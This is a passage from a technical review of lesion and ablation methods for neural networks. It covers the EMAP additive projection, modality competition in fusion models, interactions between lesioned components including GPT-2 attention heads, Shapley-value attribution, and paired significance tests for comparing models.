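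Larger lesions show what a model falls back on. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) disabled the attention heads that contributed most to a small model's handling of images. With 50 heads disabled, the model still wrote captions but relied heavily on what captions usually contain.

### Projecting a network onto separate predictions

A network may lose accuracy when either modality is shuffled and still do nothing more than add two separate opinions. To test for this, Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed the empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). It replaces a trained network's outputs with the closest ones that a sum of separate predictions could produce:

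$$f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

Here $t$ is the text and $v$ is the image, though the method works for any two inputs. The researcher runs the network on every text paired with every image in the test set, including the mismatched pairs. For example $i$ out of $N$, the projected output is

$$\hat{f}(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

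The first term is the average output for this text over all images, and the second is the average for this image over all texts. Each includes the network's overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. One equation in the paper has a plus sign there, but the algorithm and the worked example have a minus sign. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive function comes closer to the network's outputs in squared error over all pairs.

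Suppose a network judges from words and voice whether a speaker is pleased, and a positive output means yes. It has learned that praise in a flat voice is sarcastic, and that a complaint means the speaker is displeased, whatever the voice.

| | Warm voice | Flat voice | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Complaint | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Column mean | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

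For praise in a warm voice, the projected output is 0.1 + 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.5. The same calculation for the other cells gives

| | Warm voice | Flat voice |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Complaint | 0.1 | −0.7 |

Every output has moved by 0.4, but only the output for a complaint in a warm voice has changed sign. If the test set has one clip of each kind and the original network gets all four right, the projection gets three right, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. If the test set contains only warm praise and flat complaints, the table of outputs is the same but accuracy stays at 100%. The network has learned an interaction in both cases, but the clips in the second test set can be classified without it.

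Hessel and Lee first tried the projection on tasks that require interactions. On artificial data whose labels depended on the product of two inputs, it reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images that its designers had balanced to make answers harder to guess from the text alone, it reduced a transformer's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%.

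On six of seven tasks built from social media posts, the projection barely reduced performance. In classifying the sentiment of tweets with images, for example, a linear model on the joined text and image features scored 76.1%, and a more flexible model that could represent interactions between text and image scored 80.9%. The projection of the flexible model, which has no such interactions, still scored 80.7%, so most of the 4.8-point gain came from reading each modality better. Researchers who compared only the two models, as is usual, would have attributed the gain to interactions.

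A network that keeps its accuracy after the projection may still depend on both inputs. With one yes-or-no feature in each modality, thresholding an additive score can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules, including "both must be positive". It fails only on "exactly one is positive" and its opposite. With three features in each modality, Hessel and Lee sampled over five million random rules and found none that an additive score could fit exactly. They also warned that a projection result applies to one trained model on one dataset, so a better model might find interactions on the same task that the tested model missed.

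The projection takes $N^2$ runs for $N$ test examples, or only 1,521 for the 39 test clips of the emotion study. For large test sets, Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of about 500 examples. The emotional stories differ in length, which is a harder problem because a researcher would have to trim the clips before pairing one speaker's voice with another's words.

Replacing a fusion module with concatenation is a much weaker lesion than the projection. If only a linear layer follows the joined vectors, the result is additive, like an average of separate networks' predictions. But in Wu and colleagues' Simple Fusion Transformer (SFT), the joined vectors are followed by a transformer and an LSTM, which can both learn interactions.

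### Why an extra modality can lower the score

Networks trained on several modalities together sometimes score below a network trained on the best one alone, even though they could in principle learn to ignore the extra inputs and do no worse. *MOSAIC* (2026) traces the standard explanation to Wang, Tran and Feiszli, who argued in 2020 that modalities overfit and generalise at different rates, so no single training schedule suits them all.

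Competition between the modalities makes this worse. Suppose a network predicts a rating by adding a contribution $a$ from the voice and a contribution $b$ from the face, and trains on half the squared error. The gradient for the face encoder's weights $\theta_b$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_b} = (\hat{r} - r)\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial \theta_b}$$

The factor $\hat{r} - r$ is the whole network's error. If the voice encoder quickly fits the training clips, this error shrinks towards zero and the face encoder almost stops learning, even if the face would have given better predictions for new speakers. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes the same effect in networks that concatenate their modalities and train on one shared loss.

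In an audio-visual network with plain concatenation, *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) reports that the visual part stayed below 48% accuracy during joint training, although vision alone could reach 53.4%. The audio part did not consistently reach the 65.0% it achieved alone. To help the weaker modality, engineers have tried slowing the dominant modality's learning or randomly withholding modalities during training, but according to *AIM* (2025), existing methods for this generally reduce the stronger modality's accuracy somewhat.

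Competition between modalities distorts the credit a fusion module receives, because the usual baseline concatenates its inputs and so may suffer from that competition. With all three modalities, the Memory Fusion Transformer led the SFT by .30, but .20 of that lead is the SFT's own drop when the face and voice were added to the words.

A fairer baseline would average the predictions of separate networks, each trained on one modality. The modalities cannot compete during training in this setup, so a fusion module that beats the baseline does more than avoid that competition. Its advantage may still come from better use of each modality, which researchers can check with the EMAP projection.

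### A strong modality inside a fused network

Fusion might also harm the dominant modality. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2026) argues that this happens when every modality attends to every other, because the strongest then takes in noise from the weaker ones. Its main dataset, MultiHuSE, contains 2,407 clips of actors delivering humorous lines, which the network sorts into five classes. Text is by far the most useful modality for this task.

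Their alternative, inverted asymmetric fusion, leaves the text vector unchanged and has the audio and video vectors attend to the other modalities. Each modality then has its own classifier, and a small gating network sets the weight of each classifier's output. Before fusion, the researchers also train the audio and video encoders to imitate the text network.

Kenneth and colleagues examined the fused networks by scoring each pathway separately, passing one modality's vector through the classifier and skipping the final combination. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for their stronger text encoder with two video encoders, VideoMAE and PE-Core.

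| Network | Fused | Text path | Audio path | Video path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, VideoMAE | 72.4 | 56.4 | 63.7 | 67.4 |
| Inverted, VideoMAE | 76.9 | 74.9 | 48.4 | 56.7 |
| Symmetric, PE-Core | 74.3 | 55.3 | 65.5 | 69.7 |
| Inverted, PE-Core | 78.1 | 74.9 | 54.9 | 62.2 |

Text alone scored 74.9%, so symmetric fusion with VideoMAE appears to have lowered the text pathway's score by 18.5 points. Kenneth and colleagues call this strong-modality collapse. But the fused network scored only 2.5 points below text alone, so most of the information in the text must have survived somewhere.

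Video alone scored 41.0% with VideoMAE and 45.6% with PE-Core, but the video pathway in the symmetric networks scored 67.4% and 69.7%, which suggests that it had picked up information from the text through attention. After this exchange, the two pathways no longer separate the modalities, so a low score for the text pathway does not show that the network lost the text information.

The symmetric network's classifier is another problem, because it was trained on all the pathways together and never on one alone. Kenneth and colleagues acknowledge that the errors fit a mismatch between the classifier and a single pathway's output, and that their test shows whether the old decision boundary still works but not whether the information is recoverable. Training a new classifier on the text pathway's vectors would show whether it is. In the inverted network, the text pathway's score had to stay at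 74.9%, because the pathway is a frozen copy of the text-only network and its classifier.

The fused scores are better evidence. On MultiHuSE, inverted fusion beat symmetric fusion by 4.6 points with VideoMAE and 3.7 with PE-Core, and it was the only method that always beat text alone. The two designs differ in both their classifiers and the direction of attention, so the gain may not come from the asymmetry. On MUStARD, a sarcasm dataset where sound and video are stronger than text, the best inverted network scored 83.3% and its symmetric counterpart scored 82.5%, but the difference was not significant.

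Kenneth and colleagues also replaced the learned gate, which weights each pathway, with equal weights. On MultiHuSE with PE-Core, accuracy was 78.0% with equal weights and 78.1% with the gate, so learning the weights had no measurable benefit there. On their other two datasets, the gate added between 0.7 and 1.5 points.

The concatenation baseline was sensitive to the choice of video encoder. It scored 76.3% with PE-Core, slightly better than text alone, but 64.3% with VideoMAE, more than ten points worse. The two encoders differ by less than five points when used alone. Inverted fusion beat concatenation by 12.6 points with VideoMAE but by only 1.8 with PE-Core, so a researcher who tested only VideoMAE would have credited it with a much larger gain.

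### Replacing the fusion module

Almost any fusion module can look essential if its replacement is weak. In *Subject-Invariant Cross-Modal Decoding of Perceived Speech from Brain Recordings*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a network called SICMD to identify which of 128 segments of speech a person was hearing. It combines magnetoencephalography (MEG), which follows brain activity closely in time, with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates it better but is much slower. They compared four ways of fusing the two signals.

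| Fusion method | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 1.1% |
| Multiplication | 31.8% |
| Concatenation | 39.4% |
| SICMD's method | 43.5% |

Guessing among 128 segments would succeed 0.8% of the time, so the cross-attention version scored barely above chance. (The published table gives chance as 0.1%, but its chance level of 7.8% for the first ten choices fits 128 candidates.) An existing network, trained with a different procedure, scored 26.0% from MEG alone, so cross-attention did not preserve information available in one of its inputs.

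The cross-attention version most likely did not train properly, perhaps because of unsuitable settings or an error in the code. Zhang and Chen report no training scores for it, so the checks suggested for B2-Trans, such as trying to memorise a few examples, are worth running here too. Until someone runs them, the 42-point gap is not evidence that cross-attention suits this task badly or that SICMD's method is good.

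The important comparison is with concatenation, which Zhang and Chen's method beats by 4.1 points. They report that their method's advantage over random guessing, cross-attention and multiplication was significant at *p* < .001, but they do not list concatenation. With standard deviations of 13.7 and 16.8 points across the 12 subjects, the lead could be consistent or could depend on a few people. Only the paired differences would show which.

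Raza and colleagues also replaced their fusion module. Their full model, which lets images, genes and reports attend to one another, scored .699. A late-fusion variant, which applies attention only within each modality and merges the results at the end, scored .669. Another variant kept attention between modalities but applied it in two stages, first to images and reports and then to genes, and scored .660. Since this variant scored below late fusion despite keeping attention between modalities, some of the full model's .030 advantage over late fusion may come from how well each arrangement trained rather than from interactions between modalities.

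A replacement gives more precise evidence if it keeps the module and changes only the rule under test. *Separating Module Gain From Transport Plan Contribution in Audio-Visual Dynamic Facial Expression* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a module that recognises facial expressions in film and television clips. The module computes a transport plan, a table of weights that determines how much of each short slice of sound reaches each video frame. The paper's score is the average of the accuracies for each expression.

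Adding the module to an existing network raised the score by 0.87 points (90% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.32). Pham and colleagues then trained a variant with the same number of parameters in which every frame receives the same average of the sound. The full module beat this variant by only 0.17 points (interval −0.02 to 0.36), so most of the gain could come from the extra path between sound and picture rather than from the plan. *MokA* (2025) found something similar in multimodal language models, where several modules for exchanging information between modalities all beat a baseline without one.

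When the same trained networks were lesioned at test time, without retraining, replacing the plan with uniform weights lowered the score by 0.72 points. The trained network therefore relied on its plan, even though a network trained without one did almost as well. Giving each frame another frame's weights lowered the score by only 0.20 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so there is no clear evidence that matching particular sounds to particular frames helps.

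All these differences are small, and Pham and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Because the five folds share training clips, they repeated the analysis with intervals 1.5 times as wide. Only the 0.87-point gain over the original network remained clearly above zero, but that comparison reversed under the evaluation procedure they had used during development.

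## Removing several components: interactions and shares of credit

Most of the lesions described so far removed one component from an otherwise complete network. The resulting drop in score measures what that component adds when all the others are present, but the drops can't be treated as shares of the full score. With words alone, removing the transformer from the Simple Fusion Transformer (SFT) lowered the score by .13, and removing the LSTM lowered it by .31. These drops add up to .44, more than the full model's score of .34.

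In biology too, the vast majority of studies perturb one element at a time, as Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues noted. To find out how two components depend on each other, a researcher has to remove each one alone and both together.

### Redundancy and mutual dependence

Suppose that a network scores .40 and has two components, attention and recurrence, that carry information across a clip. Its score might depend on them in any of these ways:

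| Relationship | Both present | Attention only | Recurrence only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | .40 | .25 | .15 | .00 |
| Redundant | .40 | .40 | .40 | .00 |
| Mutually dependent | .40 | .00 | .00 | .00 |

If recurrence and attention are independent, removing recurrence lowers the score by .15 and removing attention lowers it by .25, which add up to the .40 lost when both are removed. If they are redundant, either one is enough to keep the full score. Neither single lesion then lowers the score, and a researcher who ran only single lesions might conclude that the network needs neither component. If they are mutually dependent, each single lesion lowers the score by the full .40, and the two drops add up to .80, twice the loss from removing both.

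The interaction measures this dependence. If $v(AB)$ is the score with both components, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ are the scores with only one, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with neither, the interaction is

$$I = \big[v(AB) - v(B)\big] - \big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

The first bracket is what $A$ adds when $B$ is present, and the second is what it adds when $B$ is absent. Swapping $A$ and $B$ gives the same result. The interaction is 0 for the independent components, −.40 for the redundant ones and +.40 for the mutually dependent ones. It equals the sum of the drops from the two single lesions minus the drop from the double lesion. Statisticians call an experiment that runs all four combinations a two-by-two factorial design.

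Whether two lesions appear to interact depends on the scale of the score. Suppose each lesion alone raises a language model's perplexity from 10 to 20, and both together raise it to 40. The double lesion adds 30 points, more than the 20 from the single lesions combined, which looks like redundancy. On the loss scale, which is the natural log of perplexity, each lesion adds 0.69 and both add 1.39, so there is no interaction. Researchers should choose the scale before they look at the results.

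### Interactions between attention heads

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured interactions in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They used 1,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the model should name the person who has appeared only once. To lesion a head, they replaced its output with the output it produced on a sentence with no repeated name. They measured performance by the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names.

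Earlier research had identified 26 of the heads as the circuit for this task. Lesioning those 26 lowered the score by 4.75, but lesioning all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The explanation lies in the other 118 heads. Lesioning them in the intact model lowered the score by 1.44, whereas lesioning them after the circuit had gone raised it by 1.08. These heads help the intact model and push the damaged one towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is the difference between those effects, 2.52. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues define interactions between lesioned parts with the opposite sign, so they report −2.52.)

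The effect of removing some individual heads also depended on which other heads were present. Removing one head lowered the intact model's score by only .05, but lowered it by .31 once the researchers had removed the heads that copy the right name into the answer. Removing another head raised the intact model's score by .36 but lowered the damaged model's score by .24. Single lesions alone would make the first head look nearly useless and the second harmful.

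However, similar behaviour alone does not show that components are redundant. Earlier research had classed three heads as backups for the name-copying heads, but these three had about the same effect whether or not the name-copying heads were present.

A researcher can also start from the damaged model and restore one head at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this by running the model on the sentence without a repeated name and inserting one head's output from the original sentence. The head with the largest effect when restored alone raised the score by 2.58, but removing it from the intact model lowered the score by only .29. Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name all ranked among the 26 most important when heads were removed singly, but only one did when heads were restored singly, because a restored head has little effect if the later heads that use its signal are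 not working. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the two measures was only .15.

### The emotion study as a two-by-two design

Four of Wu and colleagues' networks form a two-by-two design, with the transformer present or absent and either simple or memory fusion. These are their test scores for two combinations of inputs:

| Inputs and fusion | Without transformer | With transformer | Gain |
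|---|---|---|---|
| All three, simple fusion | −.02 | .14 | .16 |
| All three, memory fusion | .28 | .44 | .16 |
| Face + words, simple fusion | .17 | .35 | .18 |
| Face + words, memory fusion | .31 | .36 | .05 |

With all three modalities the interaction is zero. The transformer adds .16 under either kind of fusion, and memory fusion adds .30 with or without the transformer. (The calculation relies on the minus sign that the published table lost. With a score of +.02, the transformer would add .12 under simple fusion and the interaction would be .04.)

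With face and words, B1-LSTM scores .17. Adding the transformer alone, which gives the SFT, raises the score to .35, and adding memory fusion alone raises it to .31, but adding both raises it only to .36. The interaction is therefore −.13, which looks like redundancy. The gain from memory fusion is .01 when measured against the SFT but .14 when measured against B1-LSTM.

Unfortunately, the pattern does not hold on the validation clips. These are the interactions for all four combinations of inputs:

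| Inputs | Test clips | Validation clips |
|---|---|---|
| All three | .00 | +.08 |
| Face + words | −.13 | .00 |
| Voice + words | +.09 | +.08 |
| Face + voice | −.11 | −.15 |

On the validation clips, the transformer's gain does not depend on the fusion method when the inputs are face and words, although results on the test clips suggested redundancy between the two components. With all three modalities, the gain on the validation clips depends on the fusion method, whereas the test results suggested independence.

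Two of the interactions keep their sign, but even these need careful interpretation. With voice and words, the interaction is positive only because the transformer lowered the score on the test clips by .09 under simple fusion and made no difference under memory fusion. It does not mean that the transformer and memory fusion help each other.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a single drop, because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two. If the four networks' scores on a clip were unrelated, the standard error of the test interaction for face and words would be about .09, so −.13 would be well within the range of chance. The real error may be somewhat smaller, because a clip that is hard for one network is often hard for another. Wu and colleagues could have settled this by calculating it for each of the 39 clips, but they did not report a test of the interaction.

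Even with more data, the comparison would be flawed, because "adding the transformer" means something different under each kind of fusion. The SFT has one transformer after fusion, while the Memory Fusion Transformer has three before it. With all three modalities, the stated vector sizes imply that the SFT's single encoder has about three times as many attention weights as the Memory Fusion Transformer's three encoders combined. The interaction therefore mixes the effect of the fusion method with the effects of the encoder's position and size. A cleaner comparison would use a network with three separate encoders, followed by concatenation and an LSTM. Its encoders would match those of the Memory Fusion Transformer, so only the later stages would differ.

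### Dividing the score with Shapley values

Even when the interaction is known, someone may want a single number for each component. The most common answer is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Imagine building the network by adding its components one at a time, and recording how much the score rises when component $i$ arrives. The rise depends on which components are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For a set $N$ of $n$ components,

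$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

Here $T$ is any set of components without $i$, and $|T|$ is the number of components in it. The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of such sets of that size. The formula averages component $i$'s gain over all sets of each size, then averages over the sizes.

The shares add up to the difference in score between the full network and the network with none of the listed components. As *Neuron Shapley* (2020) sets out, a component that adds nothing to any set gets zero, and two components that add the same to every set get equal shares. If the score is a sum of several scores, a component's share is the sum of its shares in each, so its share in an average over 39 clips is the average of its shares in the individual clips. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all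 these conditions.

With two components there are only two orders. For the transformer and the LSTM on words alone, the known scores are .34 with both, .21 with only the LSTM and .03 with only the transformer. The shares are

$$\phi_{\text{transformer}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(.34-.21)+(.03-v_0)\big], \qquad \phi_{\text{LSTM}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(.34-.03)+(.21-v_0)\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the score of a network with neither. Wu and colleagues never trained that network, which would rate each window from its own words alone. If it scored 0, the transformer's share would be .08 and the LSTM's .26. If it scored .10, the shares would be .03 and .21. The LSTM is ahead by .18 in both cases, because $v_0$ affects the two shares equally, but the transformer's share of the total falls from about a quarter to an eighth.

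The shares depend even more on how well the lesioned variants trained. The formula does not adjust for poor training, so a badly trained variant shifts credit from one component to another. If better settings had raised B2-Trans from .03 to .20 and $v_0$ were 0, the transformer's share would have been .165 and the LSTM's .175. If instead B1-LSTM had scored .43, as a later single-LSTM network did on the same clips, with the other scores unchanged and $v_0$ still 0, the transformer's share would have been −.03.

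### Multi-perturbation analysis

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) brought the Shapley value into lesion research with multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA). MSA treats the parts of a network as partners in a venture and the network's performance as the proceeds they share. The researcher lesions many combinations of parts, measures performance after each, and calculates every part's share. In the same year, *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* applied this kind of calculation to experiments on spatial attention in cats.

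In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006) used MSA on small artificial networks that controlled simulated creatures. The creatures had to stand still on food for an exact number of steps before eating it. Each network had ten neurons, few enough that they could test every combination of lesions. To lesion a neuron, they randomised when it fired but kept its average firing rate, so the rest of the network still received a normal amount of input. They found that tasks with longer waits produced networks in which more neurons shared the work.

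Single lesions can be very misleading. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, and it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They lesioned its neurons and connections one at a time, then in combination. Removing one neuron with all 11 of its connections had little effect, but removing only one of those connections, from the neuron to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion.

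The puzzle comes from another of the 11 connections, which brings in a signal from an input neuron. Cutting only this input did no harm, and cutting it together with the self-connection restored the network's performance. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect and first described it in cats. In a simplified version, the network scores 1 when it plays properly and 0 when it does not:

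| | Input intact | Input cut |
|---|---|---|
| Self-connection intact | 1 | 1 |
| Self-connection cut | 0 | 1 |

The self-connection has a Shapley value of +½, and the input has one of −½. Fakhar and Hilgetag's full analysis gave the same signs and ranked the neuron as the most important in the network, although removing it alone had almost no effect.

In *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, Dixit and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a much larger network, the 56-billion-parameter language model Mixtral-8x7B. They calculate a unit's share of each value in a model's output, such as each pixel of an image or each possible next token, rather than a single share per unit. This shows which outputs a unit affects and by how much.

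### The cost of running every combination

Testing every combination of $n$ components requires $2^n$ variants, which is 16 for four components, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. With four components, retraining each variant with five seeds would take 80 training runs.

For test-time lesions, researchers usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. They draw a random order, remove the components one by one in that order, and record the change at each step. Averaging each component's changes over many orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders. For twenty components, that would take about 20,000 lesioned runs, compared with about a million to test every combination.

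Sampling reduces the number of runs, but many of the remaining runs can still be uninformative. The Shapley formula gives equal weight to every size of set, so half of its comparisons involve networks that have lost about half their components or more, and trained networks often fail after losing far fewer. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the hybrid language model with 24 layers, removing six layers at random reduced accuracy to about chance. If heavier lesions do the same, about three quarters of the comparisons for any layer would be between two networks that both perform at about chance. Those comparisons would add noise to the shares but almost no information. A researcher can avoid much of this by using a finer score, such as the loss, or by grouping the layers into a few larger components.

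Studies that retrain the network for each combination of components can save runs with a fractional factorial design, which tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used one to study four optional aids for a coding agent that sets up scientific simulations. The researchers chose this design because removing one aid at a time would miss two aids that help only in combination. They ran eight of the 16 combinations: the complete system, the system with no aids, and the six systems with exactly two. If each aid counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, these are the combinations whose four numbers multiply to +1.

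Each aid is present in four of the eight variants and absent from the other four, and the difference between the two groups' average results estimates its effect. Interactions between pairs of aids cancel out of that difference, but each of these interactions is mixed with another. If the aids are $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, the eight results cannot separate the interaction between $A$ and $B$ from the one between $C$ and $D$. The researchers therefore added some more combinations, including one with three aids that they expected to do best. Two of the aids also relied on the same checking program, so the estimate for one partly included the other's contribution, and no choice of combinations could fix this.

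Another way to save runs is to assume that only a few of the many possible interactions matter. AIhub describes SPEX, a framework that uses signal processing and coding theory to find those few from a manageable number of ablations.

Some combinations cannot be run with the existing components. Including or removing attention, recurrence and memory fusion gives eight possible variants of the emotion network, of which Wu and colleagues trained five. One of the missing three has simple fusion and neither a transformer nor an LSTM, and would have taken little compute to train. The other two use memory fusion without recurrence, which would require redesigning the Memory Fusion Network to work without its built-in LSTMs.

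### Why a fair share does not explain a mechanism

With two components, the Shapley value has a simple relation to the single-lesion drop $\Delta$:

$$\phi_A = \Delta_A - \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Each component's share is its own drop minus half of the interaction. The equal split is a fairness convention and doesn't correspond to anything in the network. In the example of attention and recurrence, each component receives .20 whether the two are redundant or mutually dependent, even though the network with redundant components can lose either one without harm and the other network cannot. Anyone who reports shares should therefore also publish the scores used to calculate them.

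The shares also depend on how the researcher divides the network. Two mutually dependent components with a joint score of .40 get .20 each. If the researcher counts the first component as two parts, both essential, each of the three parts gets .13. The first component then gets .27 in total, although the network has not changed.

An engineer also can't use shares of credit to decide what to remove. If a text-only SFT will have an LSTM anyway, the drop of .13 is the relevant number for deciding whether to keep the transformer. The transformer's share of .08 includes a comparison between two networks without an LSTM, which the engineer isn't considering. In the Space Invaders network, the input connection had a large negative share, but cutting it from the intact network would not have improved play.

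Fakhar and Hilgetag also distinguish how much an element contributes, which a Shapley value measures, from what it computes, which it doesn't. They used Shapley values to identify the two connections worth studying, but found the mechanism by recording the neurons' activity during play. Both connections led to the neuron for the action "do nothing". The input connection excited this neuron and the self-connection inhibited it, so when they cut only the self-connection, the neuron became overactive and the player stopped moving.

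## Paired tests across test examples

Interactions and Shapley values are only as reliable as the average scores used to calculate them, and those averages depend on the examples in the test set. Every network in the emotion study would have scored differently on a different 39 clips. Before attributing a drop in performance to the removal of a component, a researcher needs to know how large a drop the choice of clips alone could produce.

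### Comparing two models clip by clip

The two models being compared in a lesion study are normally scored on the same test clips. If a speaker mumbles through one clip, both models will probably do badly on it, which lowers both averages but hardly changes the gap between them. An unpaired test treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different clips, so it counts this shared difficulty as noise. A paired test removes the shared effect by subtracting one model's score from the other's on every clip.

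Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two models' scores on clip $i$, and let $d_i = a_i - b_i$. Each difference departs from the mean difference by

$$d_i - \bar{d} = (a_i - \bar{a}) - (b_i - \bar{b})$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the clips gives the variance of the differences:

$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across clips. An unpaired test uses only the first two terms. If both models' scores have the same spread $\sigma$, the variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of .5 halves it and a correlation of .9 removes nine tenths of it. (Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired formula for language models, but a worked example there puts the saving at a correlation of .5 at one third. The formula gives one half.)

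The paired *t* statistic divides the mean difference by its standard error, which is the amount the mean would typically vary from one set of clips to another:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

$s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences. With 39 clips, a value of *t* beyond about ±2.02 gives *p* < .05.

Researchers in language processing used to compare two systems with tests that assumed the systems' results were independent. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* found that this assumption was often false, which made the tests understate the significance of real differences.

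### How much pairing helps

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two language models that each solve about half the problems, these are the differences in percentage points that would reach *p* < .05:

| | One answer per problem | Many answers per problem, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 | 8 |
| Paired | 8 | 2–4 |

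The top left figure follows from the size of the test. If a model solves half of 164 problems, its score has a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, and a difference must be about twice that standard error to be significant.

Pairing and averaging remove different kinds of noise. Some problems are harder than others, and pairing removes much of this variation because similar models tend to fail on the same problems. But a language model may also solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. This randomness is independent between the two models, so pairing cannot remove it, but averaging over many attempts can. Each method alone leaves the other kind of noise, which is why it gets only to 8 points.

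Pairing can reveal a difference that an unpaired analysis would miss. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, testing them on 500 software problems. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons of open language models, an unpaired test would typically need 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one to detect the same gap.

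Once trained, the emotion networks give the same series of ratings each time they process a clip, so averaging repeated outputs would change nothing. The nearest equivalent is to average over several training runs.

### Choosing a paired test

The *t*-test suits numerical scores if there are enough examples for the mean difference to be roughly normal. A score such as the CCC, which is bounded and can be very uneven across clips, may need more examples than usual.

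| Test | Use it for | Main assumption, besides independent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Paired *t* | Numerical scores on a few dozen examples or more | The mean difference is roughly normal |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Numerical scores with a few extreme differences | Without a real effect, differences are symmetric around zero |
| Sign-flip permutation | Numerical scores, especially on small test sets | Without a real effect, the models are interchangeable on every example |
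| Paired bootstrap | Intervals, and scores computed on the whole test set at once | The examples represent the population well |
| McNemar | Answers that are right or wrong | Without a real effect, each model is equally likely to win a disagreement |

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. This limits the influence of extreme clips, but it means the test doesn't assess the change in the mean. Suppose a lesion changes the scores on five clips by −.02, −.03, −.04, −.05 and +.60. The mean rises by .09, but the negative ranks add up to 10 and the positive rank is only 5, so the Wilcoxon result is in the direction of harm. For claims about average performance, the *t*-test or the permutation test is the better match.

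In a sign-flip permutation test, the researcher gives each difference a random sign, recalculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The *p*-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the real one. The test doesn't require a formula for the distribution. But with only five clips there are 32 patterns of signs, so even if one model does better on every clip, the two-sided *p*-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or about .06.

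For a paired bootstrap, the researcher draws 39 clips at random from the 39, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean difference on this new set. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the means form an interval. The same procedure works for scores that cannot be averaged over examples, such as one CCC computed over all the clips joined together, if the researcher recomputes the whole score for both models on each draw.

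McNemar's test uses only the examples on which exactly one model is right. If model A alone is right on $n_A$ of them and model B alone on $n_B$, then

$$z = \frac{n_A - n_B}{\sqrt{n_A + n_B}}$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 gives *p* < .05. When Zadeh and colleagues removed the attention and shared memory from their fusion module, it classified six fewer of 686 segments correctly. If the full model won on six segments and lost on none, an exact version of the test gives *p* = .03. If it won on 46 and lost on 40, then *z* is 0.65 and *p* is about .52. The two accuracies alone cannot separate these cases.

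The choice among suitable tests seldom matters much. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, five tests for right-or-wrong answers all had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%. In one real comparison, a gap of 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, the usual McNemar test gave *p* = .049 and the exact version gave .054. A result that is significant under only one version of the test is too weak to support a claim.

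### The text-only comparison

Wu and colleagues published enough to check their tests roughly. Any figures below that are not in their paper are recalculated from its published summaries, which are rounded to two decimals.

With words alone, removing the transformer lowered the Simple Fusion Transformer's score by .13, with *t*(38) = 2.30. Dividing the difference by *t* gives a standard error of about .057. The 95% interval for the difference is then

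$$.13 \pm 2.02 \times .057$$

or about .02 to .24. The transformer's contribution could therefore be almost nothing, or it could be more than two thirds of the full model's score of .34.

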